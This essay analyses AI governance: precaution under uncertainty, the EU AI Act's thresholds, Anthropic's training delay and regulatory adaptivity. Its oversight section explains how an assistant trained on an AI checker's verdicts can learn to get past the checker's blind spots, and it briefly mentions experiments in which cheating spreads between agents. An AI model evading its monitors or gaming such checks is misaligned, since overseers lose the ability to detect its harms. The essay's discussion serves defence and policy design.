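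The evidence about AI, however, is incomplete in a different way. In February 2020 officials did not know how deadly the new virus was or exactly how fast it spread, but they knew that infectious diseases multiply, because one case can cause several more. Malcai and Shur-Ofry asked courts to settle for less evidence about the details, but they thought there was ample proof of the general pattern. With AI, the general pattern is itself in doubt, because many of the known dangers are flaws that systems share but do not pass to one another. Red-teaming can show that a model is able to help with a cyberattack, but not that the resulting harm would double every few days.

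### Why the growth of harm matters

The numbers in this example are invented and do not come from Kolt and colleagues. Suppose a danger, if real, has caused 1 unit of harm so far, and the total doubles every week. Precaution stops all further harm but imposes a burden of 1 unit a week. A regulator can act now or wait ten weeks, by which time everyone will know whether the danger is real.

After ten doublings the total harm is 1,024, so waiting adds 1,023 units if the danger is real. Acting now costs 10 units more than waiting, whether or not the danger is real. If p is the probability that it is real, the average cost of waiting is 1,023p, and acting now is cheaper whenever p is above 10/1,023, or about 1%. Other patterns of growth give very different answers:

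| How the total harm grows | Harm added by waiting ten weeks | Acting now pays if the danger is more likely than |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every week | 1,023 | 1% |
| Doubles every week until it reaches 50, then stops | 49 | 20% |
| Doubles every two weeks | 31 | 32% |
| Rises by 1 every week | 10 | 100% |
| Doubles every five weeks | 3 | Never pays |

Exponential growth alone therefore doesn't justify precaution. In the last row, harm grows exponentially, but acting now costs more than it saves even if the danger is certain. With these costs, harm has to double about every three weeks or faster for early action to be worthwhile. The length of the wait also matters. If the regulator would otherwise take fifty weeks to act, as a legislature easily might, even harm that doubles every five weeks grows by 1,023 units. Precaution over that period costs 50 units, so it is worthwhile if the danger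 is more than about 5% likely.

The case for precaution does not require exponential growth either. A flaw in a foundation model can reach every product that uses the model on the day the model is released, so the harm may jump at once instead of doubling repeatedly. A jump from 1 unit of harm to 1,024 justifies as much precaution as ten doublings, provided the regulator acts before the release. Kolt and colleagues could base part of their case on such jumps, which fit their examples of shared flaws better than the comparison with a pandemic does.

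The example assumes that precaution works perfectly, which favors the case for it. If acting now prevents only a tenth of the harm, the figure in the first row rises from 1% to about 10%. New Zealand could close its own border, but one country or company that slows its AI development does not stop the others.

Nobody has measured a growth rate for harm from AI comparable to the one for Covid-19. Kolt and colleagues give growth rates for computing power and training data, which are inputs to AI, not harms. METR's task lengths measure ability, and more able models may do more good as well as more damage. Experiments in which cheating spreads between agents show that such spread is possible, but not how fast it would be outside the laboratory.

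In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) suggests a way to get some of the missing numbers. The US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and Carpenter wants it to do the same for the most severe AI risks. Even rough estimates of the losses would be useful under deep uncertainty, because a regulator who knows roughly how large a loss would be can work out how likely it must be to justify a precaution of a given cost.

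### The risks of precaution

The calculation above supports the precautionary principle in allowing early action, but not in requiring developers to prove their products safe, because it assumes that the precaution ends once the facts are known. A developer who has to prove safety may wait much longer. The Oslo gym study shows that a lack of early harm proves little, so it is unclear what evidence would ever be enough, and the losses from precaution keep growing in the meantime.

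The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a more basic objection in "Beyond the Precautionary Principle" (2003). He argued that precaution creates its own risks, so a rule against taking risks forbids both acting and doing nothing. Strict drug approval rules protect patients from dangerous drugs but also keep some patients from getting drugs that would have saved them. In 1976 the United States vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never came, and halted the campaign after some of them developed a rare nerve disorder.

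The same problem arises with AI. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, thinks advanced models are likely to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously, so holding such models back would also weaken those defences. He adds in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that a general halt could let authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

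Malcai and Shur-Ofry answer critics of the precautionary principle by limiting it, like their proportionality test, to fast-growing systemic risks. This works well when only one of the competing risks is of that kind. For example, infections can double every three days, but the damage from closing gyms for a month does not. It works less well if acting and waiting could both be catastrophic, as Amodei's worry about authoritarian states implies. Sunstein later accepted a narrower form of precaution against catastrophes, as long as governments also weigh its drawbacks.

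Another defence of precaution abandons cost-benefit analysis. In January 2020, Norman, Bar-Yam and Taleb argued in *Systemic risk of pandemic via novel pathogens* for restricting travel early, because a society that repeatedly risks ruin will eventually be ruined. If each exposure carries a 1% chance of ruin, the chance of surviving a hundred of them is 0.99 to the power 100, or about 37%, and it falls towards zero as exposures continue. This is a good reason not to assess each risk in isolation, but it gives no guidance if slowing down and pressing on could both lead to ruin. Kolt and colleagues keep cost-benefit analysis, which can at least compare the two.

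That comparison depends on their claim that the downsides of early action "often" add up instead of multiplying. This is probably true of a few extra guardrails, but the downsides of a long delay in developing AI may multiply, because discoveries lead to further discoveries. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, expects AI to be able to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

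If the benefits lost to precaution also start at 1 and double every week, ten weeks of precaution lose 1,023 units, the same as the harm from waiting, and acting now is worthwhile only if the danger is certain. But the asymmetry disappears only if the benefits compound as fast as the harm. If the weekly loss from precaution grows by 10% a week instead, the total is about 16 units, and acting now is worthwhile when the danger is more than about 1.6% likely. The objection is therefore much stronger against a long general pause than against a brief, specific measure aimed at something that spreads fast.

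### Resilience

Some critics would put less effort into preventing dangers and more into making society able to withstand them. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society through gradual adoption. They favour resilience, which includes better defences against cyberattacks and institutions that can notice harm and recover from it. One advantage under deep uncertainty is that nobody has to predict which model will cause trouble. Hospitals with good backups are better off whether an attack comes from an AI agent, a criminal gang or a careless employee.

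Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan developed the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly but think the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast it transforms society. They accept that slowing down "can buy valuable time", but they object to protecting existing arrangements for their own sake, citing resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. They call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and want it to become central, alongside other defences such as alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend.

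If they are right about the pace, most harms will grow slowly enough for regulators to watch and respond, which weakens the case for acting on thin evidence. The argument applies less well to attacks, because an attacker doesn't need the training, approval and new procedures that a hospital needs before it can rely on an AI system. Resilience takes time to build, so a government that relies on it has to start before the evidence of harm is complete. The two approaches would differ most over a model whose release might cause irreversible damage.

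### How much evidence to wait for

In 2025 researchers disagreed about how much evidence AI policy needs. In *Science*, Rishi Bommasani, Sanjeev Arora and colleagues argued that scientific understanding should inform AI policy and that policy should speed up the production of evidence. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) took a similar approach in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, work they discussed with the state's governor, Gavin Newsom. They count modelling, testing and historical comparisons as evidence, not only harm that has already happened. This position is attractive because rules based on poor evidence may address the wrong danger and be hard to repeal.

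*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that a high standard of proof tends to favour inaction. Some harms are easier to measure than others, and AI companies hold much of the relevant information. Companies that want to avoid regulation can also keep calling for more research, as tobacco companies did. The paper therefore recommends that governments begin with rules that produce evidence, such as requiring companies to report information and give outside researchers access. Kolt and colleagues share the worry about deliberate delay and adopt its idea of "evidence-seeking" policy.

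Both sides want governments to collect more evidence, and neither wants to wait for a disaster. They differ mainly over what regulators should do until they have that evidence. In the worked example, the harm caused by waiting would fall from 1,023 units to 31 if a reporting rule revealed the truth after five weeks instead of ten. When harm grows quickly, faster evidence can therefore prevent most of the harm that precaution would, with fewer drawbacks. This works only if useful evidence exists that early, which Malcai and Shur-Ofry doubt.

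### Anthropic's training delay

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it, and to improve its alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no security incident or credible suspicion of one prompted the decision, and that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

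In a comment on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one reader questioned how much the delay had set Anthropic back, asking whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tried to estimate how long the delay postpones dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the group's model gives a median of only two to three days, which the group considers slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues.

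Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. Lifland estimates that this would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if the company kept to it while AI was speeding up its own development. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, by 37 days. In both estimates, the 14-day wait gains more time than the six-week delay because it is repeated for every new model.

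All these figures measure only time gained. They exclude the value of making the next model safer and harder to steal, which was Anthropic's main reason for delaying training. If the extra six weeks prevented a theft of the weights, they would be worth far more than a three-day postponement.

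## Rules that adapt and thresholds that trigger them

Adaptive governance began in ecology. In the 1970s the Canadian ecologist C. S. Holling argued that nobody could reliably predict how a forest or a fishery would respond to management, so managers should treat each policy as an experiment. A fisheries agency with the fixed goal of a healthy stock would set a catch limit, count the fish a year later and lower the limit if the stock had shrunk. The ecologist Carl Folke and colleagues extended the idea to the institutions around such agencies. *Artificial intelligence, complexity, and systemic resilience in global governance* (Ilcic, Fuentes and Lawler, 2025) describes the result as a mix of official and informal networks, shared learning and community involvement.

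The legal scholar J. B. Ruhl, who brought these ideas into American environmental law, also pointed out that agencies in the United States have little room to learn as they go. They have to justify a rule in detail before they adopt it, and courts then review the justification.

Kolt and colleagues want AI regulators to revise their rules as new information arrives while preserving society's broader goals. A change to an AI rule is therefore adaptive only if new information prompted it and the goal stayed the same. A government that raises a fishing catch limit because an election changed its priorities is not adapting the rule in this sense.

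### Four frameworks and what became of them

Kolt and colleagues compare four AI frameworks that had ways to change built into them. Most of the changes came after they wrote.

| Framework | How it was meant to change | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management framework of the US standards agency NIST (January 2023), voluntary | Regular review, with public comment | NIST added a supplement on generative AI in July 2024. A year later the White House told it to remove certain topics. |
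| China's interim measures on generative AI (August 2023), binding | Replacement by a general AI law | No such law had replaced them by the end of 2025. Separate rules on labelling AI-generated content took effect that September. |
| US executive order on AI (October 2023), binding | Agencies had wide discretion, and any president could amend or revoke it | President Trump revoked it in January 2025. |
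| EU AI Act (August 2024), binding | The European Commission can amend some provisions and rely on standards and codes of practice | EU legislators amended the Act itself in July 2026. |

The executive order ended for political reasons. Before he took office, Trump had promised to repeal it, so the decision did not depend on what agencies had learned from developers' reports. His replacement order also changed the goal, giving priority to American dominance in AI. NIST's supplement, by contrast, was adaptive, because it responded to the rapid spread of generative AI after the framework came out. The White House's later instruction to delete references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion reflected the new administration's priorities. China's labelling rules responded to the spread of synthetic content, but they added to the interim measures without revising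 them.

The European case is more mixed. Kolt and colleagues expected the AI Act to be difficult to amend, yet legislators amended it less than two years after it entered into force. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the main duties for high-risk AI systems from August 2026 to December 2027 for systems used in listed areas such as employment, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The official reason was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The Commission's guidance was also late. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* dates the draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk to 19 May 2026, less than three months before the duties were originally due to begin.

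This new information concerned the readiness of regulators and companies, not the danger of AI. There was also political pressure. In July 2025 the heads of dozens of European companies, including Airbus and ASML, had publicly asked for a two-year pause.

The same amendment banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. Legislators cited the spread of "nudification" apps since they passed the Act. The ban fits the definition of adaptive governance well, because new evidence of harm led to a new rule that serves the original goal. It also illustrates the delay that worries Kolt and colleagues, because the apps were already in wide use.

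The postponement makes later adaptation harder. Kolt and colleagues praise the Act's requirement that companies keep detailed records on high-risk systems, but this duty is among those postponed, so regulators will wait longer for that information. The amendment also removed the Commission's power to impose a standard template for monitoring systems after they go on sale, and provides for a voluntary one instead. Legislators wanted to give companies more flexibility, but regulators may find it harder to compare reports in different formats.

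### Does the AI Act overlook cascades?

Kolt and colleagues argue that the AI Act misunderstands systemic risk. The Act defines it partly in terms of "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. They think this arguably equates systemic risk with large-scale harm, and overlooks the unpredictable way risks spread between connected systems.

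The full definition, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, contains more than they quote. The risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, through the models' reach or through the negative effects. It must also be one "that can be propagated at scale across the value chain", which runs from a model's developer through the companies that build products on the model to their customers.

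The missing words weaken the criticism. A model's reach can be enough to meet the market-impact requirement, even if no one foresees a particular harm, and the value-chain clause explicitly covers spread. But that clause describes spread from a model to the products built on it, which is usually a common-cause failure. The definition does not mention failures that pass between unrelated systems, such as one firm's trading agent setting off another's. A cascade among many ordinary models would probably fall outside the definition, because the risk must be specific to the most advanced models. The European Commission also describes systemic risks as "risks of large-scale harm", which is how Kolt and colleagues read the Act.

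Other definitions in the Act do account for interaction. Foreseeable misuse includes misuse that results from a system's interaction with other AI systems, and a "serious incident" can be one that leads only indirectly to the disruption of critical infrastructure. These provisions help regulators deal with individual systems and past accidents, but they do not require anyone to study how a group of AI systems might fail together.

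The word "foreseeable" may also be less restrictive than Kolt and colleagues suggest. In English negligence law, for example, the kind of harm generally has to be foreseeable, but not exactly how it came about. An engineer can foresee that an overloaded grid might collapse without knowing which tree will touch which line. If European courts read the AI Act the same way, it could cover many cascades whose details nobody could predict.

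### Changing the list of high-risk uses

According to the European Commission (2025), the AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI, and the Commission must review the list every year. Kolt and colleagues say it is unclear what information would lead the EU to add or remove an entry.

Article 7 of the Act gives a partial answer. According to Better Regulation, the Commission can add a use to the list only if it falls within an area already listed and poses at least as much risk as the uses already there. The Commission must consider how widely people use the system, how independently it acts, whether it has caused harm or serious concern, and whether people can reverse its decisions. It must also weigh the system's benefits and the protection that other laws provide, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 7*.

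The Act specifies the kinds of information that matter, but not how much of each is enough. For example, it sets no number of documented complaints that would justify adding a use to the list. Kolt and colleagues do not consider this vagueness a defect, because they think detailed rules cannot anticipate every case.

The Commission can add a new use only within an existing area, which is a greater obstacle to adaptation. If a danger appears in an unlisted area, the Commission has to ask legislators to change the Act. Even its limited power under Article 7 applies only from December 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 7*.

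### A threshold that operates before harm

The AI Act already contains a threshold that can trigger regulation before a model has harmed anyone. Under *Article 51* (activeMind.legal), a general-purpose model has systemic risk if tests show that it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic calculations. The developer of a model with systemic risk has to evaluate it, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

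Developers can estimate this figure before training begins. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of training tokens, then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. With 20 trillion tokens, it needs 1.2 × 10²⁵ and the presumption applies. The two models might be almost equally capable, but the threshold gives regulators an early signal that is easy to obtain.

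This is close to what Kolt and colleagues ask for, although they do not discuss it. The regulator acts on incomplete evidence, and the developer must show that the model is safe enough to avoid the extra duties. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that a developer can contest the presumption with evidence about what the model can do.

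A fixed compute threshold goes out of date as training methods improve. Suppose that each year developers need only a third as much computing power to reach the same level of ability. A model that took 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train in 2024 would take about 2.2 × 10²⁴ in 2026 and fall outside the presumption, though it would be no less dangerous. The Commission can change the threshold and can also designate a model that falls below it. Annex XIII of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) lists the criteria for designation, which include the model's size and training data, its benchmark results, its autonomy, the tools it can use and its number of users. The Act presumes a high market impact once a model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

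The legal standard also changes as models improve, because it defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model can therefore lose that status when better ones are released. But if the concern is that a model could help someone make a weapon, that danger remains after the model loses the status.

### Measuring interconnectedness

In 2024 Shur-Ofry proposed that regulators consider a system's interconnectedness when they assess its risk under Article 7 of the EU AI Act. An AI error in email or web search, which the Act does not clearly treat as high-risk, could spread to a hospital or a transport network. But the new criterion might not cover the email example under the current Article 7, because the Commission can add only uses in areas already on the Act's high-risk list.

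Shur-Ofry does not explain how to measure interconnectedness. Counting connections would be easy but misleading. An AI tool that emails summaries of laboratory results to 500 doctors has many more connections than one that controls a single hospital's oxygen supply. But doctors can read the results themselves if the email tool fails, while a failure of the oxygen tool may kill patients within minutes.

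A better measure would account for what stops working when the AI system does, how quickly, and whether a substitute is available. It would also distinguish between systems that only read data and those that can act on other systems. There is a precedent in banking, where the Basel Committee, which sets international standards, scores the global importance of large banks. Interconnectedness makes up 20% of the score and is measured largely by what each bank owes other financial institutions and what they owe it. Banks already record these debts, but for AI, regulators would first have to require companies to report which models their important services depend on.

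Shared flaws need a different measure. Shur-Ofry compares a few dominant models to network hubs, whose failure can affect many systems at once. One option is the chance that two randomly chosen AI products use the same model. If three models supply 70%, 20% and 10% of a country's AI products, that chance is 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1², or 54%. With ten equally popular models, it would be 10%. A regulator could calculate this figure from market data without mapping any connections, though the true exposure may be higher because different models can share weaknesses.

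### Oversight at scale

Kolt and colleagues accept automated oversight because they doubt that people can check AI by hand on a large enough scale. They also warn that using AI to evaluate the safety of other AI could create dangerous feedback loops, but they do not explain how automated oversight could avoid them.

The danger depends on whether the checker has the same blind spots as the system it checks. Suppose an assistant gives a million answers a day, 1,000 of them harmful, and an AI checker misses a tenth of those, letting 100 through. Adding a second checker whose mistakes are unrelated to the first's would reduce this to 10, but adding a second copy of the same checker would still let about 100 through.

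A feedback loop forms if the developer trains the assistant on the checker's verdicts. The assistant learns to avoid the 900 harmful answers that the checker catches, but nothing discourages the other 100. The checker then flags almost no harmful answers, and the developer may conclude that the assistant is safe. If the developer also uses the verdicts to train the next checker, that checker may miss the same kinds of harm.

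People can interrupt this loop without reading every answer. If one answer in 1,000 is harmful, reading a random sample of about 3,000 gives them a 95% chance of finding at least one harmful answer, whether the assistant gives a million answers a day or a billion. Human audits of automated checkers are therefore practical for fairly common faults. But a fault that occurs once in ten million answers would require a sample of about 30 million, so regulators would have to search for it deliberately, for example by red-teaming.

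### Open standards and fixed thresholds

The paper also contains a tension over what form rules should take. Kolt and colleagues prefer open-ended standards, which leave regulators room for judgement, but they also want risk thresholds that lead to timely action. They don't specify those thresholds. A standard such as "drive at a reasonable speed" can cover conditions its drafters never imagined, but someone has to decide later what was reasonable. A speed limit is cruder, but a police officer can enforce it at once.

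Montana used an open-ended standard for daytime driving from 1995 to 1998, until the state's supreme court found it too vague to enforce. AI regulators who rely only on standards could face similar disputes when they need to act quickly.

The two can work together if a fixed threshold starts the process and an open standard governs what follows. The AI Act's rule on computing power works roughly this way. Exceeding a set amount automatically triggers extra duties, but the developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can apply the duties to models below the threshold. A similar rule for Kolt and colleagues' red-teaming example might require a developer to notify the regulator within days if a model passes a specified test of dangerous ability. The regulator would then use its judgement to decide whether tighter safeguards were necessary.

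### Opposite conclusions from complexity

People who agree that AI is complex disagree about what governments should do. Howell (2024), in *The AI ecosystem is complex and dynamic*, an essay for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, criticizes existing rules on much the same grounds as Kolt and colleagues, arguing that European and American rules address risks regulators already know about and neglect surprises that arise from the wider system. Howell reaches a more cautious conclusion, calling for "regulatory humility" and for letting developers adjust their models as people use them. This is not simply a case for fewer rules, because Howell also wants broad cooperation and forward-looking leadership.

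Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, goes further and argues that governments should rarely pass laws for specific technologies. Dickinson draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek rather than on complexity science. Hayek held that the knowledge needed to plan a society is scattered among millions of people, and that much of it cannot be written down. Dickinson adds that large companies tend to shape the rules meant to control them, and that detailed laws become obsolete but are hard to repeal.

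Dickinson's main example is the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law from the 1980s. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that a police officer had not broken it by searching a licence-plate database for personal reasons, when he was allowed to use the database for work. The court warned that the government's interpretation would make it a crime to embellish an online dating profile. Dickinson would rather have courts apply general principles, such as those on fraud and negligence, to each new technology. Kolt and colleagues have a similar preference for broad standards, but they want regulators to apply them before harm occurs.

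LaForge, Slaughter and colleagues call for much more extensive reform. In *Complexity and the Global Governance of AI*, they propose a global observatory to track AI risks, and public research on the scale of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. They worry that a few companies control the data and computing power on which AI depends. But they share some of Dickinson's caution, and warn that policymakers who panic over a new ability may lock in features that later prove dangerous.

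Paz (2025), in *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance*, rejects fixed risk categories because companies redesign their products to avoid them. Paz argues that regulators should instead map how companies and users influence one another, simulate a rule before adopting it and revise it afterwards. Paz bases this approach on research into why engineering students drop out of university. Universities have years of records on students, but Paz acknowledges that AI regulators have nothing comparable. A simulation of how AI companies would respond to a new rule would therefore rest on much weaker evidence.

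Complexity implies that companies and governments will both make unforeseen mistakes. It does not show whose mistakes will be harder to correct, so it cannot settle this disagreement alone. Dickinson thinks bad laws last longer than the problems they were meant to solve. Kolt and colleagues think harm from AI can spread too fast to repair. LaForge and colleagues add that private control of AI may become permanent unless public institutions counter it. Paz assumes that regulators can learn enough from models of the system to intervene well.

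Some laws on new technology become rigid, but others are too easy to discard. The Supreme Court took some 35 years to narrow the anti-hacking law, whereas the American executive order on AI lasted less than 15 months, and European legislators revised the AI Act before most of its high-risk duties had begun. Dickinson's alternative also has a weakness because courts usually act only after someone has suffered harm and sued. This may work well when a chatbot defames an identifiable person, but it offers little protection against a fault that reaches thousands of products before the first case comes to trial.
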